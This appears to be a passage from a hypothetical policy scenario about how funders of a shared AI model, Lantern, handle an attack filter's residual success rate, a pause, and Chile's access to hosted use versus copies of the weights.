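The contractor installs a new filter on Tuesday 9 March, and by Thursday the attack succeeds only once in 20 attempts. Britain considers this good enough. German officials calculate that at that rate an attacker who tries 50 times has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Both sides agree on the test result and the arithmetic, but they disagree about how much risk to accept in return for protecting the grid, and no clause in the agreement settles that.

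On Friday 12 March, Canada withdraws its support for the pause. Lantern returns after 11 days, and Germany keeps its own users off, as it is free to do.

Chile's hosted access is due to start on Monday 15 March. Germany objected on 2 March and no other funder supports the objection, so it expires on 1 April and Chile gets access 17 days late. Chile is not a party to the agreement and was not represented in any of the talks.

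Giving Chile a copy of the weights, however, needs every funder's consent. Germany refuses, and its refusal never expires. Britain has to tell Chile that it promised something it had no right to give. The consent rule has prevented the one step that nobody could have reversed, but it does not help a Chilean operator that cannot use the hosted version because it cannot legally send grid data abroad. Britain and Germany could argue about this for years, as they did about the Typhoons.

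If an American company had built Lantern, the Germans could have sent their log to Washington and suspended their own users, but they could not have paused the model for anyone else. If Washington had found the flaw itself and cut off all foreign users, Britain and Germany would have received the evidence within days, and their listed defenders would have kept working. On 31 March Washington could have renewed the restriction for another 30 days, and the other British and German users would have had to wait.
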